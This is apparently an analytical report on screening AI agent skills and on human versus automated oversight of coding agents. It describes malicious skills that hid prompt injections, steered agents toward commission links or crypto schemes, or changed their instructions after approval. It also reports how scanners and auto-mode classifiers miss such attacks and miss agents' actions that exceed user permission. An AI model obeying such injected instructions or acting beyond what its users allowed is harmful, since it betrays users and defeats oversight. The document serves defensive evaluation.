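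The pipeline has kept changing since June. The Chinese technology company Tencent supplied another scanner, A.I.G, whose results ClawScan also uses as evidence but not as a verdict. In September, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still listed VirusTotal, though only as supplementary evidence. By late November, it listed SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan's own risk analysis, but not VirusTotal. ClawHub had also begun to reject certain files that A.I.G couldn't inspect. A firm can easily adopt that last rule for its own agents by refusing anything its checks can't read.

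### What a verdict does, and when staff see a case

By November, the marketplace was showing users a status for each skill:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | The audit found no visible issue above low risk |
| Review | The user should read the findings first, though the skill may be legitimate |
| Warn | The audit found a high-impact concern, so the user should take extra care |
| Malicious | The user should not install the skill |

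Two other statuses cover audits that are unfinished or have failed. Each skill also has a risk level, which measures how much power it would have if it worked as intended. A skill that posts to a company's public accounts might get Review with medium risk because it can do real damage even when used honestly. ClawScan checks whether a skill's permissions and contents are disclosed and fit its stated purpose, so it doesn't treat a skill as malicious just because it is powerful.

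In an example audit from May, ClawHub's *Skill Publish* (2026) notes that ClawScan reads the skill's files without running the skill. A Pass therefore provides no evidence of how an agent behaves once it has the skill. A sandbox run could provide that evidence. OpenClaw tells users that a Pass doesn't replace their own judgement.

The Review status leaves doubtful cases to the person who wants to install the skill, who may have no security training and needs the skill for a job. In the June data, ClawScan had rated 25,504 versions (38%) suspicious. With warnings this common, users will probably learn to click past them, as Axelsson expected of staff who face too many false alarms. An organisation that admits agents to its payments system would need to send such cases to someone who is free to refuse.

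ClawHub's staff get involved mainly when someone complains. In February, a publisher who disagreed with a flag could email them. By May, according to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, the owner of a flagged skill could request another scan, and owners of moderated content might be able to appeal by explaining what had changed or why the flag was wrong. The later guide, OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, tells the owner of a blocked version to download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. It offers an appeal form to people who can't sign in because of an account ban.

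Users can report skills that the scanners wrongly passed. According to Tessl's *ClawHub Moderation*, a copy of the staff guide in another skill registry, a moderator reads the report, records a decision and can hide the skill. Staff can also restore a hidden skill, withdraw one version, order a new scan or ban the publisher, and they must give a reason. When a moderator restores a skill, the original scan findings stay on file, so a later reviewer can see that a person overruled the scanners.

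ClawHub checks publishers for signs of abuse every day and automatically warns those who reach a threshold. If a publisher is still over the threshold at the next eligible check after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without waiting for staff. It doesn't use less certain signals in this process.

These procedures give people more influence than SwarmScore's design does, because a user's report can reopen a case in which the scanners found nothing. But someone has to notice the harm first, and a user whose password is stolen may never connect the theft with a skill installed a month earlier. OpenClaw's guides don't describe staff examining a sample of the skills that passed, which a marketplace could do to look for new attacks before they harm users.

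### Five skills that got through

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills that ClawHub's checks had missed. Its study covers February to May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks and before NVIDIA's scanner was added. The analysts found five that users could still download. After they reported them, OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts.

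Three of the skills delivered conventional malware. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets, and led to a program that steals data from Macs. ClawHub had given one of these a Pass and the other no verdict, so the second had apparently been listed without a completed check. The third claimed to connect an agent to services such as Reddit and Spotify. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly identified it in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May.

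The other two skills used the agent's actions for profit. One, called money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from a website the publisher controlled before answering any question, and then recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The user saw what looked like expert advice. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time without changing the skill.

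The second, letssendit, organised many people's agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. Each agent sent money to the operator's digital wallet. Once enough had joined, the operator bought a new token at its lowest price before giving any to the agents, and then launched it publicly. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated purchases for real demand, which would let the operator sell at a profit and leave those buyers with the losses.

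Unit 42 describes both schemes as novel. Until now, the argument that harm often lies in an action's purpose has rested on an invented example about firewall logs, and these schemes support it with real ones. Recommending a broker and buying a token are ordinary actions for a financial agent, so to see the problem, a reviewer has to work out who profits and whether the user would have agreed.

This is the closest field evidence that people find new kinds of attack that automated checks have missed, but it is limited because only two of the five skills used new methods. The two TradingView skills repeated a pattern that had appeared in more than 300 skills from the February campaign, and JFrog's warning about the third was two months old. In those three cases, the checks missed attacks that security researchers already knew about, so better upkeep of the automated system might have been enough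 to catch them.

Unit 42 explains what each skill did but not how its analysts picked the five from tens of thousands, so it is also unclear how much of the discovery was human. They may well have used automated searches. Unit 42 also does not publish ClawScan's reasoning on the two financial schemes. The judge may have missed the commission links, or it may have detected the instruction to use them and classified it as consistent with a skill that recommends financial products. Missing the links would be a detection failure, while accepting the instruction would be a disagreement about what the marketplace should allow, which a clearer rule could settle without a person reviewing every case.

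The analysts were expert investigators who had months to work and could choose what to examine, whereas a staff reviewer has minutes for each submission and can't choose. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills its analysts opened, how many hours they spent or how many malicious skills they overlooked, so nobody can calculate their recall or compare it with the scanners'. The company also sells security products, including Koi's, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a marketplace's own checks are insufficient. The specific findings are still credible, since OpenClaw acted on all five.

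Unit 42 recommends that organisations check who published a skill, read its source files line by line and monitor which outside addresses it contacts after installation. Monitoring can reveal behaviour that nobody could see before admission. It would also suit the agent that pays invoices. If that agent normally contacts only the accounting system and the bank, a message to an unfamiliar address is a reason to stop it, whatever its earlier reviewers concluded.

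### A skill that changed after approval

In June, the security firm AIR showed that human reviewers and automated scanners can both wrongly approve the same skill. The Hacker News (2026) reported that AIR wrote a test skill advertised as a way to build web pages with one of Google's design tools. The firm submitted it to a popular GitHub collection of 156 skills, whose maintainers must approve every change, and they accepted it after a few days. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those connected to another marketplace, skills.sh, also marked the skill safe.

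The skill told agents to follow setup instructions on an outside web page that AIR controlled. At the time of review, the page led to genuine documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems.

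AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that number, and AIR advertised its upcoming managed marketplace for skills alongside the results. Even a single installation, however, would demonstrate the same weakness.

The demonstration is weaker evidence about human review than about scanning. The Hacker News doesn't report who accepted the skill or how closely they read it, and the maintainer of a free collection may only have checked that the skill looked useful. AIR chose the collection for its reputation, since about 36,000 GitHub users had starred it to show they liked it. The new skill benefited from that reputation, and AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

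More careful reading might not have helped, since the harmful instructions did not exist yet. A good reviewer could still have objected that the skill depended on a page its publisher could later rewrite, and that the page's address didn't belong to Google. Software can catch the first problem by flagging every skill that takes instructions from an outside page, but this would also stop some legitimate skills, and somebody would have to decide which to exempt.

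Any approval, by a person or a machine, applies to particular files at a particular time. ClawHub's daily scans in February partly addressed this because they could check old skills against new knowledge, but rescanning a package doesn't reveal changes to an external website. The money-radar skill shows that criminals already exploit this gap, since its publisher could change the recommendations after the skill was installed.

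Whole agents are more exposed to the problem than skills. A supplier that hosts an agent can replace its model, rewrite its instructions or connect a new tool overnight, and the customer may see no difference. A firm that approved an invoice agent in March could be using a substantially different one by May. For its approval to remain meaningful, the firm would have to require notice of such changes, repeat the relevant checks and keep the agent's payment limits in force in the meantime.

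### Curated catalogues and the flood of submissions

About three weeks before AIR's demonstration, the security consultancy Trail of Bits reported that malicious test skills had passed the scanners of ClawHub, skills.sh and Cisco. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* advises organisations not to use public marketplaces for agents that do sensitive work, and instead to keep a curated catalogue of skills that their own people have approved. It also recommends knowing where each skill comes from, fixing the exact version in use (pinning) and controlling who may add or update skills.

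Firms that make scanners answer that people can't read everything. In its February report, Koi argued that once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills, "manual review can't keep up". ClawHub's growth makes this plausible. Between Koi's first and second counts, the marketplace gained more than 7,800 skills in 15 days, or over 500 a day. By April, Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) had reported a scan of nearly 50,000. In June, OpenClaw said it was scanning thousands of publication events every day, including new versions of old skills. At half an hour each, reading even 2,000 a day would take 1,000 hours.

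Both sides have something to sell or promote. Koi offers a tool that checks skills against its database, and Trail of Bits maintains its own public catalogue. Their positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. A public marketplace has to process whatever strangers submit, while an organisation only has to examine the skills it intends to use, and few organisations would want more than a small fraction of those on ClawHub.

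Suppose a finance department allows 40 skills, and each publisher releases one update a month. Reviewing every update for half an hour would take 20 hours a month, which is substantial but manageable. Pinning reduces the work further, because the department can keep using the approved version and examine updates only when it wants them. However, employees must then wait for new features and sometimes for security repairs. Pinning also covers only what is inside the package, so if a skill relies on outside instructions, the department would have to copy them into its own catalogue or refuse the skill.

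A department can use scanning alongside the catalogue. ClawScan is open-source software that can run several scanners and a model judge, according to its listing on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages. A department could use it to reject known malware before anyone reads the skills, then have a person examine every skill that remains, including those with a clean result. On ClawHub, by contrast, a clean result normally ends the process unless a user complains. The extra step is practical for a department because it has dozens of candidates instead of tens of thousands.

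However, a catalogue's quality depends on the people who approve its contents. The collection that accepted AIR's test skill held just 156 skills, few enough for someone to read them all, and a maintainer had to approve every addition. But its small size didn't ensure that anyone had the time, training or responsibility to review them carefully. A firm that keeps its own catalogue needs to name the person who approves each addition and give that person time to read it.

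## Malicious-skill studies: detectors measured against human judgement

A firm that gives someone half an hour to read each skill still needs to know how many malicious skills that person will recognise, and how many a scanner would have caught at lower cost. The five skills that got past ClawHub's checks can't show either number. In 2026, several research groups assembled large collections of skills, labelled each one malicious or harmless, and counted how often detectors agreed with the labels. The results are fairly good evidence about scanners but much weaker evidence about people, because people decided the labels in most cases.

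### Known malware and newly written attacks

In *MalSkillBench* (June 2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and its mirrors, starting from public security reports and recovering deleted files from old versions. Two researchers read each one and confirmed it was malicious. Another 27 malicious skills came from existing scanners' test files.

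The remaining 3,214 were new. Each attack was written by a language model modified to comply with harmful requests, with real malware or known prompt injections as examples. The model then hid the attack in a copy of a legitimate skill. A coding agent used the skill in a sandbox while software recorded the files it opened, the programs it started and the addresses it contacted. The researchers kept a skill only if these records or a second language model confirmed the intended attack. For the harmless group, they took ClawHub's most downloaded skills and relied on the marketplace's own screening, so a few may be malicious.

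VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 skills found in the wild but only 21.6% of the whole collection. Much of the difference arises because hundreds of the wild skills used the same method, which VirusTotal detects well. Of the 703 wild skills, 609 delivered malware, usually by asking for a fake prerequisite as in the ClawHavoc campaign, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of them. It caught just seven of the 66 that stole data or credentials or gave themselves extra privileges.

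The published totals also show how four scanners performed on the 3,241 malicious skills that did not come from the wild:

| Scanner | Wild skills caught | Other malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 87.9% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 77.2% | 18% | 2.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent's A.I.G) | 74.0% | 89% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 98.2% | 92% | 36.6% |

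The wild and generated skills differ in kind as well as age, and many of the generated ones contain no malware file for VirusTotal to find, so its drop from 88% to 7% doesn't prove that scanners recognise old attacks better than new ones. It is fairer to compare only the skills that deliver malware. VirusTotal caught 73.3% of these across the whole collection, including 605 of the 609 wild ones, which means it caught only about three of the 220 generated ones. The exact number depends on how many of the 27 scanner test files also delivered malware. Even if all of them did, VirusTotal caught less than a tenth of the malware-delivery skills outside the wild group.

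This is good evidence that a signature scanner mostly recognises attacks that someone has already reported, though it probably exaggerates the gap. Security companies had publicised many of the wild skills, which gave antivirus firms time to add signatures, and some of the generated skills may point to download addresses that host no real malware.

Scanners that use a language model didn't follow the same pattern. AI-Infra-Guard caught a larger share of the other skills than of the wild ones. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because some wild skills contain little more than a short description and the name of a fake package, so the model has little to analyze.

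These scanners' wider coverage comes with more false alarms. Sentry's Skill Scanner with a language model had the best overall results, catching 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagging 23.4% of the harmless ones. If it performed equally well on 10,000 agents applying for admission, 100 of them malicious, it would catch 98 of the malicious agents but also flag about 2,320 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

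### Attacks written as instructions

An attacker can put the harm in a skill's code or in the instructions that the agent reads. The detailed results of *MalSkillBench* don't support its abstract's claim that the strongest detector collapses on prompt injection. Sentry's scanner caught 99.8% of the code attacks and 97.6% of the prompt injections. Detection rates fell much further for other scanners, from 99.2% on code to 74.8% on prompt injection for AI-Infra-Guard, from 96.5% to 83.1% for Cisco's scanner with a language model, and from 46.9% to 18.7% for Cisco's scanner without one.

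AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's model-assisted scanner did worst on skills that insert biased or false content into an agent's answers, catching 35.8% and 32.1% of them. The money-radar skill on ClawHub worked in a similar way, steering users towards products that paid its publisher a commission. Legitimate skills also specify an agent's role and what it should recommend, so a scanner has to determine whether such instructions serve the task the skill advertises.

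*SkillsMetric*, an August 2026 study of static analysis, points to the same weakness. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's finding that static methods work when an attack leaves traces in a skill's structure and are less effective when the harm lies in the meaning of its instructions. Attackers can also disguise harmful code as an ordinary programming mistake, which gives a static scanner little to match.

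Real prompt injections may be harder to detect than the benchmark suggests. The researchers kept a generated injection only if it changed the agent's behaviour or the agent noticed and refused it, which excluded about 24% of candidates. GPT-5.4-mini judged these outcomes and also powered AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner in the tests. Injections with effects too subtle for that model to detect were therefore less likely to be included in the benchmark.

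Adding more scanners didn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues combined Sentry's scanner with two other tools, one designed for ordinary software packages and one for prompt injection. Counting a skill as malicious if any tool flagged it raised recall to 100%, but 99.6% of the harmless skills were flagged too. Requiring all three tools to agree cut the false-alarm rate to below 2%, but recall fell to about 36%.

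Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, tried to help a language-model judge by giving it less to read. A language model assigns weights, known as attention, to the words before it as it works out what comes next. The researchers reasoned that an agent will obey a hidden instruction only if the instruction attracts attention. Their software divides a skill into passages, such as paragraphs and blocks of code, has a small model read the whole skill, and gives each passage $s$ the score

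$$A(s)=\sum_{i\in s}\bar{a}_i.$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the average weight that word fragment $i$ of the skill receives from a short text placed after the skill. The average covers every position in that text and every attention head (a part of a layer that assigns its own weights) in the small model's last four layers. A passage's score is the sum of $\bar{a}_i$ over its fragments. A larger model reads the five highest-scoring passages and decides whether any of them is malicious.

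In a laboratory test using a variant of this score, the top five passages included the attack in 18 of 21 malicious skills, but the judge flagged only 11 of the 21. The judge often missed the attack even when shown the right passage.

The attention-based detector was more successful on skills from three public marketplaces. It flagged 109 of 131 confirmed malicious skills, while the same judge reading each skill in full flagged 81. Its advantage came from 82 skills that hid a harmful step inside a useful-looking tool, of which it found 68 and full reading found 37. Etteib and colleagues think that pages of harmless documentation make the harmful step harder for the judge to detect.

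People may have the same difficulty with long skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a near-copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations. The attacker had added three lines to the original 484, telling the agent to run a "backup" script that secretly uploaded the user's files. A reviewer could easily skim past those lines, but software that compares two versions of a file would show them at once. A firm that reviews skills or agent updates should give its reviewers such a comparison.

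### How many malicious skills a search misses

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They used pattern matching and a language model to flag 4,287 as suspicious, then ran each of these for up to 60 seconds in a sandbox containing fake passwords and keys. Of these, 762 did something that called for a closer look. Two of the researchers examined those 762 separately and confirmed 157 as malicious, counting a skill only if both considered it at least probably malicious.

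The registries eventually removed all 157 skills, which supports the researchers' judgement of those skills but doesn't show that they found every malicious one. The attacks were also less varied than a total of 157 might suggest, because 85 of the skills came from a single publisher that used the same template to imitate well-known brands.

The human reviewers mainly corrected false alarms. They dismissed the alerts for 605 of the 762 skills flagged in the sandbox, and most of those 605 were legitimate tools such as password managers and security-testing programs. The study doesn't report how long the reviews took. If each reviewer spent half an hour per skill, the reviews would have taken 762 hours in total, or nearly five hours for each malicious skill confirmed.

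To check for missed attacks, two of the researchers also examined a random 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found eight malicious skills (1.9%). These skills stored something harmful in one session and used it in a later one, whereas the sandbox detected only attacks that completed within a single session. Human review therefore found a kind of attack that the sandbox had missed, although the first filter had already marked all eight skills as suspicious. The reviewers examined about 52 skills for each malicious one they found.

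At a rate of 1.9%, the search missed about 78 malicious skills among the 4,130 candidates. Its recall among all the candidates would then be

$$\frac{157}{157+78}\approx 67\%.$$

The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eight cases. Its 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.8%. The search could therefore have missed between 41 and 156 malicious skills, which would put its recall between 50% and 79%.

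Even that range depends on how one classifies the rest of the sample. The reviewers classified 385 of the 413 skills as having triggers that did not go off during the sandbox run, and an appendix calls these skills "dormant malware". If that description is right, the search missed nearly 4,000 malicious skills, its recall was only about 4%, and about 95% of the candidates from the first filter were malicious. That last figure is hard to reconcile with the researchers' criticism of pattern matching as too imprecise, so many of the dormant skills may have contained only harmless code that runs under certain conditions. The two reviewers agreed closely on these classifications, but their agreement doesn't show what the skills would have done.

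Nobody knows how many malicious skills were among the 94,093 that the first filter dismissed. For a separate test, the researchers randomly chose 150 skills from this group to serve as harmless examples, after replacing 12 on which the reviewers disagreed. Even if all 162 skills they examined were harmless, the upper 95% bound on the malicious share would be about 1.8%, or roughly 1,700 skills, which is more than ten times the number of malicious skills the study confirmed.

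The attention-based detector's results have a similar gap. Of the 131 confirmed skills, the detector alone caught 50, the judge reading full skills alone caught 22, and both caught 59. Those numbers add up to 131, so the total includes no skill that both methods missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they count animals by trapping them twice, and they estimate the population from the overlap between the two catches. The same calculation here gives

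$$\frac{109\times 81}{59}\approx 150$$

malicious skills, of which both methods missed about 19. The detector's recall would then be 73% instead of 83%. The calculation assumes that a skill missed by one method is no more likely than others to escape the second. Both methods used the same judge, so they probably share blind spots and the true number of missed skills is probably higher.

### Watching what a skill does

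Running a skill and watching what happens can also catch attacks that scanners miss, without adding human reviewers. Truong-Le and colleagues tested this approach in November. They used 560 skills to develop their system and kept 140 for the final test, 80 malicious and 60 harmless. An AI agent tried each skill once in a sandbox for up to five minutes, with instructions to skip dangerous actions and record them. Several language models then examined the evidence and gave a verdict.

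| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and static scan | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| Files, static scan and sandbox record | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record helped the models catch nine more malicious skills and reduced false alarms from 21 to five. When the models had only the files and the static scan, the scan led them to flag too many harmless skills, but when they also had the sandbox record, it helped them catch five more malicious ones. A firm assessing an invoice agent therefore has good reason to pay for a realistic trial before paying for more people to read documents.

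The sandbox record includes more than observed behaviour, however. Because the agent skips dangerous steps, part of the record is its own account of instructions that it declined to follow. The system combines the suspicious patterns in the record into a score from 0 to 100:

$$S=\min\left(100,\ e_{\max}+0.1\sum_{\text{others}}e_i+B\right).$$

Each $e$ is the severity of a pattern (40, 70 or 100), adjusted for the quality of the evidence. The worst pattern counts in full, the others count for a tenth of their value, and $B$ adds at most 15 points when independent evidence agrees. A medium-severity instruction that the agent found in the skill but did not carry out can score $70\times 0.70=49$, above the threshold of 35 for a malicious result. The sandbox can therefore contribute to a correct verdict even when nothing harmful happens in it.

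Sandboxes can also miss malicious behaviour. Liu and colleagues found skills that acted only in a later session, and AIR showed in June that a publisher can change an outside web page after approval. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once and did not test skills designed to evade the system. On average, 40 of every 60 skills they labelled harmless came from a public list that they assumed to be safe, and they did not independently check those labels.

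The system can pass a case to a human analyst if it hasn't reached a verdict after three rounds of analysis. In the final test it never did so, even for the 12 malicious skills it missed and the five harmless ones it wrongly flagged. An escalation rule that depends on the system's uncertainty can't catch errors made with high confidence.

In one false alarm, the system's report contradicted itself. It described a tool's installation command as harmless with 100% confidence and gave the sandbox evidence a score of 27.5, below the threshold, but then declared the skill malicious with a score of 92. A person reading the report would probably have noticed. An organisation could send human reviewers the cases with conflicting findings, the undecided cases, and a random sample of confident verdicts.

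The results also depend heavily on the test. Three of the studies included Cisco's Skill Scanner and obtained very different recalls:

| Study | Skills tested | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, static version | 3,944 malicious, 4,000 harmless | 36% | 10% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, default version | 80 malicious, 60 harmless | 91% | 55% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 65 malicious, 13 harmless | 15% | 0% |

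Some of the difference comes from how the scanners were configured. Truong-Le and colleagues, for example, counted a single alert as a malicious verdict, which raises both recall and false alarms. The results also depend on which skills are tested. Etteib and colleagues drew their sample from skills that their own method or full reading had flagged, which put other scanners at a disadvantage. A supplier could truthfully advertise a recall of 91% for a scanner that would catch far fewer of the attacks a particular firm faces. The firm should ask which attacks the supplier tested and how many harmless items the scanner flagged at the same setting.

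### When people write the answer key

These studies can't show whether people would have done better than the scanners, because the correct answers are the researchers' own decisions about which skills are malicious. Measured against those answers, the researchers' recall would be 100% by definition.

Using human judgement this way can also make a good detector look bad. Suppose a collection contains 100 malicious skills, and the reviewers recognise 80 of them. A detector catches 70 of those 80 and 15 of the 20 that the reviewers missed, with no false alarms. Its true recall is 85%, better than the reviewers' 80%. Measured against the reviewers' labels, however, its recall is 87.5%, the 15 attacks that only it caught count as false alarms, and the reviewers appear perfect.

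Disagreement between reviewers gives a minimum for how often they are wrong, because if two reviewers give different answers and only one answer can be right, at least one reviewer is wrong. In Liu and colleagues' study, the reviewers agreed on 94.5% of the 762 skills, so they disagreed on about 42. (The paper describes resolving only nine disagreements and doesn't explain the difference.) Averaged over the two reviewers, the error rate was therefore at least 2.75%. It could be much higher, because both reviewers can make the same mistake.

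Reviewers disagreed far more often about the marketplace skills that Etteib and colleagues studied. Two reviewers, with three and five years of experience in computer security, read 359 flagged skills in full. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as tools for attack or security testing, and 27 as false alarms, but could not agree on the other 121, about a third. By the same reasoning, their average error rate was at least 17%, unless some of those skills have no clear right answer. The boundary between a security tool and an attack can be unclear because the same program may serve both purposes.

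The researchers excluded the 121 disputed skills when they calculated that 83% of the detector's flags were correct. If every disputed skill were harmless, the figure would fall to 47%, and if every one were malicious, it would rise to 90%. An organisation that admits agents has to approve or refuse all of them, including the disputed ones, so it needs a rule for when two reviewers disagree. For an agent with access to payments, refusing until someone resolves the disagreement is the safer choice.

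Two researchers checked the labels on 300 of the generated skills in *MalSkillBench* and agreed every time that the skill was malicious. Their task was easier than ordinary review because the sample contained no harmless skills and they could see a full record of what each skill had done in the sandbox. Their agreement suggests that the labels are reliable, but it doesn't show how well a reviewer would do with a mixture of harmless and malicious skills, no record of an attack and other work waiting.

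None of these studies tested people and detectors on the same unseen attacks with an independent set of correct answers. A contest between human and automated red teams wouldn't provide that comparison, because it measures skill at breaking into a system. Spotting an attack in a long document is a different skill, and a person may have either one without the other.

The generated skills in *MalSkillBench* would allow a fairer test. Researchers know where they put each attack and, for code attacks, have records of it running, so the correct answer doesn't depend on whether a reader notices the attack. They could mix 100 of these skills with 100 thoroughly checked ones and give all 200 to reviewers and scanners without the sandbox records. At half an hour per skill, each reviewer would need 100 hours. A reviewer who caught 80 of the 100 attacks would have an estimated recall of 80%, with a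 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. That would be precise enough to show whether the reviewer was much better than a scanner that caught a third of the attacks, but not whether they were better than one that caught 85%.

Such a test would also need to include attack methods that neither the reviewers nor the scanner's developers had seen, and researchers would need to report those results separately to find out whether people are better at recognising novel attacks. Reviewers who had read about ClawHavoc would recognise a fake prerequisite immediately, as would a scanner with the right signature.

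## Coding agents: how reliably people check what an agent does

A test with 200 skills would show how well reviewers find attacks when that is their only task. In ordinary work, the person checking an agent is usually trying to get something else done. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, provide the best evidence about this kind of review because many developers approve or refuse their actions dozens of times a day.

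Staged admission relies on the same kind of checking that these developers do, although their agent is already at work and they aren't deciding whether to admit it. For example, if a clerk has to release every payment that a new invoice agent prepares, the firm is counting on the clerk to notice any bad ones.

### How developers check their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used coding agents at least weekly for professional work, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the participants. The interviews show how some skilled developers at well-funded companies think about checking agents, but not how many errors those developers miss.

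The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits before the agent started, such as a list of things it must never delete. They planned the work with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the result. Few spent much time watching, partly because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. One developer read every line before approving it, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code, and whenever the agent corrected something, they had to check the rest again for unwanted changes.

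To save time, participants used shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the results for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent. One said they usually had to trust the model when they didn't know a software library. Another read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and released it after deciding it "looked legit".

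Trusting the agent in areas the reviewer doesn't know well is a serious weakness when a firm admits a new agent, because the firm may be buying it for work that its own staff can't do. A malicious supplier could also exploit the other shortcuts by building an agent that writes a harmless-looking plan and passes the expected tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That view is reasonable for a prototype that the developer can throw away, but much less so for payments that a firm can't get back.

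### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which introduced an automated alternative, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97% and suggests that many users were approving by reflex.

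Developers who approve nearly all of an agent's requests may well be careless, but the approval rate alone can't prove it. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses all five, plus 25 harmless ones they would rather handle differently. A careless reviewer approves all five and refuses 30 harmless ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the careful reviewer's recall is 100% and the careless one's is zero. The approval rate would be strong evidence of poor review only if many more requests were dangerous. If 100 of the 1,000 were dangerous, someone who refused just 30 requests could have caught at most 30% of the dangerous ones. The same uncertainty applies to physicians who agree with nearly all of an AI's prescribing decisions.

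Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but plans may also need changing more often. Users' settings are better evidence of impatience than these rejection rates. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of shell command, which then ran without anyone reviewing it.

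### A test with planted commands

Measuring recall requires dangerous requests that somebody has identified in advance. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because the study changed only the text that the tester saw. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, its automated check. The published totals give the full comparison:

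| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At their overall rate they would have caught about 16, so those commands seem to have been harder for people too.

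Of the evidence so far, this comes closest to testing people and a detector on the same items with known answers, and it counts against the idea that people routinely catch what machines miss. It doesn't settle whether people catch novel attacks that machines miss, because Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands and doesn't say whether any were of a kind new to auto mode. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they had little to lose. Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default and had a commercial interest in the result. It did not report how many harmless requests the testers refused. Still, if developers caught three times as large a share of dangerous commands when working on their own code, they would catch about 41%, less than half the share auto mode caught.

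Anthropic's data from real use are less convincing. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm.

### Automated checks before each action

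Auto mode allows routine actions, such as reading files or editing them within a project, without further checks. For everything else, a classifier examines the user's messages and the agent's commands. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flagged. Anthropic's earlier article reported the results of both stages:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
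|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but causes more misses. The miss rate of 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

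In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Users have an advantage over the classifier here because they know what they meant. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and repeated this advice after the tester study.

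*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand account on besthub.dev, reports much worse results from an outside stress test. Across 128 scenarios, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode doesn't send to its classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unpermitted actions it did check. As with the skill scanners, the choice of test cases can greatly change how good a check appears.

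Outside attackers can also help improve such a check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded against auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A firm could use a red team in the same way, so that human work on new attacks improves later decisions without a person having to approve each one.

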